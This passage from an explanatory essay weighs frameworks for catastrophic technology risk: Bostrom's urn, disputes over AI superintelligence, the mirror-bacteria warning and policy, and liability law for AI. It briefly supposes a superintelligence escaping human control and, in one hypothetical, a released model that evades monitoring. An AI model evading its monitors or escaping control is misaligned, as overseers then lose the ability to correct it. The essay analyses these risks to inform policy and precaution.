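Narayanan and Kapoor would put defenses close to where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can look for signs of fraud. They would also screen purchases of the materials needed for biological weapons. AI can help defenders too, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Nielsen calls this kind of response the best skeptical argument and expects it to work well in the short term. But AI may advance faster than institutions can adapt, and some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to defend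 against, as with nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply to Nielsen that control comes first, because nobody would be left to use a recipe for ruin if the first superintelligence killed everyone. Nielsen could answer that people who kept control would still face the danger of such recipes. The arguments are compatible because the first is about losing control and the second is about what happens after keeping it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence escapes control and devastates civilization and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance that people use its discoveries to do the same. The total risk is 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), and perfect control would reduce it to 20 per cent.

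Nielsen also thinks work on alignment can increase the danger by making AI systems easier to sell. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT more polite and helped it succeed, which drew money into the race to build more powerful systems. This is a reason to count the side effects of alignment research, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits.

### Is AI one ball?

A general-purpose technology has many designs and uses, though the urn metaphor suggests that each technology has a single color. A chess program and an agent that can break into computer networks are both AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish methods, such as a way of training models, from applications, such as a tool that a hospital buys. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already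 prescribed antibiotics. That was a serious mistake in one application, and it is very weak evidence about the hazards of machine learning in general.

Bostrom defines "technology" so broadly that we can draw its boundaries almost anywhere. AI as a whole looks like a gray ball, because most uses are helpful or mildly harmful. A superintelligent agent built with present methods could be a black ball even if every chess program is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss the wider category and Yudkowsky and Soares the narrower one, which explains part of their disagreement. They also disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually describe it, and so doubt that the narrower ball exists.

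Treating a technology as many separate balls in Bostrom's urn can make it look safer than it is. Bostrom modifies the urn by tying some of the balls together with string, so that drawing one pulls out others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons, because the harm from a reactor accident is mostly local and countries did not race to build reactors. But the two nuclear technologies are connected. Bostrom warns against research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper way to make reactor fuel could also make bombs cheaper.

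The connection can be even closer in AI, as Esvelt's experiment suggests. It makes sense to judge a sepsis tool by itself, because a hospital that adopts one doesn't give anyone a weapon. But the developer of a powerful general model that anyone can download and retrain can't release the safe version without also making the dangerous one easy to build.

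## What precautions follow from each way of sorting?

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it the way a hospital can withdraw a sepsis tool that fails. The right precaution depends on whether the danger comes from people not knowing about the hazard, from somebody wanting the harm, or from technology so destructive that even careful people can't handle it safely.

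### Looking for hazards nobody knows about

If the problem is ignorance, people can search for hazards, test a technology in stages, ask outsiders to check the safety argument, and wait until they know more. All of this takes time and money, so nobody can do it thoroughly for every invention.

As an invented example, suppose a hidden flaw would cost 1,000,000 units, and a year of study costs 20 units and finds 60 per cent of such flaws in time to prevent the loss. If one technology in 10,000 has such a flaw, the expected loss is 100 units and the study saves 60, so it is well worth doing. If the chance is one in 10 million, the study saves only 0.06 units. Delaying every invention for a year of study would waste nearly all the effort, so people need some way to pick out the inventions that deserve it.

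Bostrom adapts the urn metaphor to allow for this by giving the balls different textures, which could be clues to their color. For Type-0, the most useful clue is probably the one Bostrom gives when introducing the category, which is that the technology, unlike a faster phone, disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions.

The map of possible technologies that Ćirković proposed in 2024 would go much further. It would resemble the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows which inventions lead to others. Researchers could build it from expert surveys, patent records and simulations, along with scoring methods designed for vague and conflicting evidence. It could include probabilities where nobody is sure. Ćirković compares its users to a good car mechanic, who clearly understands what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every one of a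 car's tens of thousands of parts.

Mechanics learned which parts fail from many broken cars, but nobody has a similar record of broken civilizations. Ćirković objects that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge, so it would be hard to place on the map. The reply is that skeptics must prove that mapping is impossible, but even if it is possible, the map could have gaps.

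A good map of the black balls would also help malicious people find them. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing information that helps someone cause harm. Anyone who finds a hazard therefore has to decide whether to publish it.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists had to make this decision about mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria evolved to recognize natural bacteria and might not recognize mirror ones. Most antibiotics depend on handedness, so few would work. Scientists could probably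 develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but protecting every affected animal and plant would probably be impossible.

Evolution can't turn an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the cell's chiral molecules at once. The Earth's long history is therefore no evidence that mirror bacteria are safe, whereas the Moon's survival is some evidence that particle collisions are.

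Scientists had informally discussed the danger of mirror bacteria for decades, but nobody assessed it thoroughly until building one began to look possible. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, some of whom had worked toward creating mirror bacteria, published a warning in *Science* and a detailed technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

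There was time to act on mirror life. WHO puts the ability to make it at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. But according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts, including enzymes.

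Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria could have given a terrorist the idea of making one. It was probably still the right choice, because making one would take large investments and major technical advances, so a lone attacker could do little with the idea for years. Publishing the warning would have been much harder to justify if mirror bacteria were as easy to make as the bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, which needs only metal, glass and a battery.

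The warning also changed the kind of vulnerability. A release by people unaware of the danger could have been close to Type-0. Now that the danger is public, the concern is people who might build the bacteria anyway, out of malice, rivalry or overconfidence. Searching can't stop them, so other precautions are needed.

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the report suggests. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) describes one scientist's complaint that the report needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe dangerous, and how many drugs are available. Researchers can study part of this safely by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Staged tests like this work well for hidden hazards, but a small field trial of mirror bacteria would be a bad test because the bacteria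 might multiply.

### What governments and scientists have decided

Most decisions since the warning have been recommendations. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that attendees at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders.

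The UK's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". That heading is too narrow, because mirror bacteria that escaped by accident could be just as harmful as those released on purpose.

The United States has gone furthest. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous where this could have serious consequences for society, and lists creating mirror organisms as an example. But stopping privately funded research would take a new law, and the policy generally allows scientists to design dangerous organisms on a computer. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy.

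Two of the policy's rules address ignorance. Researchers must declare whether their work could be dangerous, and an independent board may audit up to 25 per cent of declarations that the work could not be dangerous. Researchers who fail to recognize and report that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty gives them a reason to look for hazards, though it could also discourage unusual work.

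Precautions against unknown hazards inevitably stop some harmless work. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. This loss is easier to accept for mirror bacteria. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from making them beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and thinks chemists could make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without a living organism.

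### Sorting precautions by intent

Sorting by intent separates accidents from misuse, and the two need different precautions. Engineers can make a system less likely to fail, but a terrorist could still use a reliable system as a weapon. Access control can help prevent that, though it doesn't fix faults that harm honest users.

Chin attaches a list of measures to each kind of risk. For intentional harm there are six:

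- checking who the customers are
- detecting and disrupting malicious use
- making models harder to steal or tamper with
- strengthening cybersecurity more generally
- making a documented argument that the safeguards against misuse work
- regulating AI as a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses

For unintentional harm there are only two, which are better accountability and analysis of why AI incidents happened.

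Both measures for unintentional harm mainly deal with something that has already gone wrong, so they suit crashes of self-driving cars much better than a Type-0 disaster. Chin's other categories include some measures that can be taken beforehand, such as tests of what a model can do (under competence) and methods for analyzing complex systems (under non-linear risks).

None of Chin's seven dimensions covers whether anyone knew about the danger. A company's engineers might warn that its new model evades monitoring, and its managers might release it anyway because they expect the problem to be rare. The managers don't intend any harm, so the case counts as unintentional. But the company would only learn from analyzing the failure what its engineers had already said, and checking customers' identities wouldn't help because the customers did nothing wrong.

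When people ignore a known danger, somebody needs the power to make them respond. A regulator could require managers to answer serious warnings in writing before a release, protect employees who raise them, and let an outside body delay the release until the company has dealt with the problem. Bostrom suggests better whistleblower systems for biotechnology, where people could also ignore known dangers. Accountability, which is on Chin's list, also helps, provided the penalty is large enough to affect the decision in advance.

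The Uber crash required action on jaywalking, which Uber already knew about, and research into the operators' inattention, which it had underestimated. Classifying the crash as an "accident" would not have shown Uber which failure needed which remedy.

### Licensing a technology, or leaving it alone

If the danger comes from the technology's own destructiveness, governments can restrict who builds it or stop anyone from building it. Licensing makes sense when trained people with good equipment can keep the risk acceptably low. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own DNA synthesis machines.

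Not building an organism makes sense when no license conditions would make it safe enough. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria took this view when they rejected even organisms with engineered containment. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology prefers licensing for dangerous research on microbes in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he calls for investment in facilities and training instead of a ban that might block research on treating disease. Better laboratories reduce the chance of an escape but don't eliminate it, so the choice depends on how bad one escape would be. A small chance may be acceptable for a treatable disease, but probably not for an organism that could spread worldwide without natural enemies.

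People who decide not to build something must also decide which steps toward it to rule out. WHO reports that some scientists would rule out making a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, so a mirror one would be an important step toward a mirror bacterium. Stopping before that step leaves a wide margin of safety but could also block useful research. Banning only the finished organism would allow that research, but once the earlier steps were done, anyone who wanted to break the ban would have much less left to do.

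### Bostrom's four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four general responses to a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. They work very differently against Type-0 than against the other types.

Stopping all technological development would prevent new Type-0 disasters, but Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. More limited restrictions are better. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Protection against Type-0 vulnerabilities has to work without anyone knowing what the hazard is. Disease monitoring and air filters could help against an organism nobody foresaw, though neither would help against a strangelet.

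Researchers often object that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that if their work doesn't affect when a discovery arrives, it is a waste of time and they should stop anyway. If it does, even a month's delay could matter. This is a good reply when people use the month to find the hazard or build defenses, but if nobody learns anything in that time, the delay only postpones a Type-0 disaster.

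Changing people's motives has limited value against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one such person would be enough with some technologies. Changing motives does nothing against Type-0 vulnerabilities, since nobody involved wants the harm.

For ordinary people, a habit of checking for mistakes would help much more than a stronger dislike of risk. In the earlier hidden-flaw example, the actors weighed a benefit of 10 units against an expected loss of 0.01, so they would have to count the loss 1,000 times more heavily before they stopped. Bostrom also doubts that people should be more cautious in general, though his doubt does not extend to cases where the worst outcome is extreme and global.

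Policing has a different problem, which is that people about to cause an accident may not look suspicious. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems flag suspicious behavior for officers to review, and the officers can send police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The system could catch someone building a bomb in a kitchen, but not physicists whose approved experiment was about to destroy the planet, because on camera they would look the same as physicists running a safe one.

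Ćirković worries that heavy surveillance could also create new enemies of civilization. This is called the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens. But if Ćirković is right, surveillance could make Type-1 dangers worse without helping to uncover a Type-0 hazard.

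Global governance could require an independent review of any experiment that creates unprecedented conditions and pay for research that no single country wants to fund, but it can't prevent a Type-0 disaster by ending a race. For mirror bacteria, it also matters after someone finds the hazard, because a ban in one country might only move the work to another.

Timing seriously limits all of these responses. Bostrom warns that governments may have very little time between seeing a vulnerability clearly and needing the protection in place, and that they could even need the protection first. They have perhaps a decade or more to prepare for mirror bacteria, but with a pure Type-0 hazard they would get no clear sign before the disaster itself.

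In a footnote, Ćirković suggests an option that Bostrom leaves out. If people settled space, which Ćirković doesn't expect soon, they could test risky technologies far from the rest of civilization. That would be an excellent precaution against a dangerous bacterium, but it wouldn't help against vacuum decay, which would reach the rest of civilization too.

### How the law uses all three tests

Courts have had to sort unintended harm for centuries, and criminal law does it by separating grades of fault. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, names four. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which a company uses an AI system to run a chemical plant and poison leaks out.

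| Grade of fault | The company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted the leak |
| Knowledge | It wanted only the plant's output but was practically certain of a leak |
| Recklessness | It knew of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and went ahead |
| Negligence | It didn't notice such a risk but should have |
| No fault | It took reasonable care |

Only the company in the first row intended harm. The other four cases would all be "accidents" in the sense that nobody wanted the harm, but the companies deserve very different treatment. (For criminal recklessness or negligence, the code also requires a gross departure from reasonable behavior, while civil courts usually require less.) A pure Type-0 disaster belongs in the last row, where punishment would be unfair and would deter nobody.

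After the Uber crash, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor's office charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a risk of death or injury. The criminal case held only the operator responsible, although the NTSB had also blamed the company's safety culture.

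Under strict liability, civil law can make people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A leading modern statement of the rule requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. This test is close to asking whether the danger is in the technology itself.

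In 1990, a federal appeals court declined to apply strict liability after a railroad car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the leak came from carelessness and not from the chemical's inherent properties, so a duty to take care was enough. By the same reasoning, a company that accidentally connects a test system to the internet should face a negligence claim. Strict liability would fit better if a training method produced dangerous systems however carefully people used it.

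Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Injured people would then not have to prove which precaution the developer missed, which is hard when experts don't know how to make such systems reliably safe. Critics can object that AI is now in common use, like cars, which are mostly exempt from strict liability for that reason. But very few companies train the most advanced systems, just as few people blast rock for foundations, though many live in houses that have them.

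Strict liability also deters little if the harm would bankrupt the developer or kill everyone who might sue. Weil therefore wants courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents, based on the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in such harm, for an expected loss of $100 million. If the release also has a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident, damages of $1 billion after that accident would make the developer's expected payment equal to the expected loss. A court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which physicists found hard even for a well-understood collider. The method also works only if a smaller accident comes first, which may not happen with a Type-0 technology.

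For strict liability to apply, the risk must also be foreseeable. A developer might have to pay for harm from dangers that people already associate with advanced AI, but perhaps not for harm from one that nobody could have imagined.

The European Union explicitly deals with undiscoverable dangers. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software such as AI systems, without proof of fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while older ones stay under rules from 1985. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

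The directive's development-risk defense lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A company's own ignorance is not enough. In a 1997 case about the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court described a study published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

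The new directive also takes account of what people could discover while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through software updates. Suppose a developer releases an AI system with a flaw that no existing test could find, and researchers publish a suitable test a year later. The developer can't rely on what people knew on the day of release if it is still updating the system.

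National law can remove the defense. Under the older rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep such exceptions and add new ones, but any new exception must be limited to specific kinds of product, serve the public interest, and be proportionate.

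Supporters of the defense argue that making companies pay for undiscoverable flaws would discourage innovation without making anyone safer. They are right about flaws that no research could have revealed. But what science can reveal depends partly on what research companies fund, and the defense weakens a manufacturer's reason to fund it by letting the manufacturer avoid liability for flaws that nobody has yet learned to detect.
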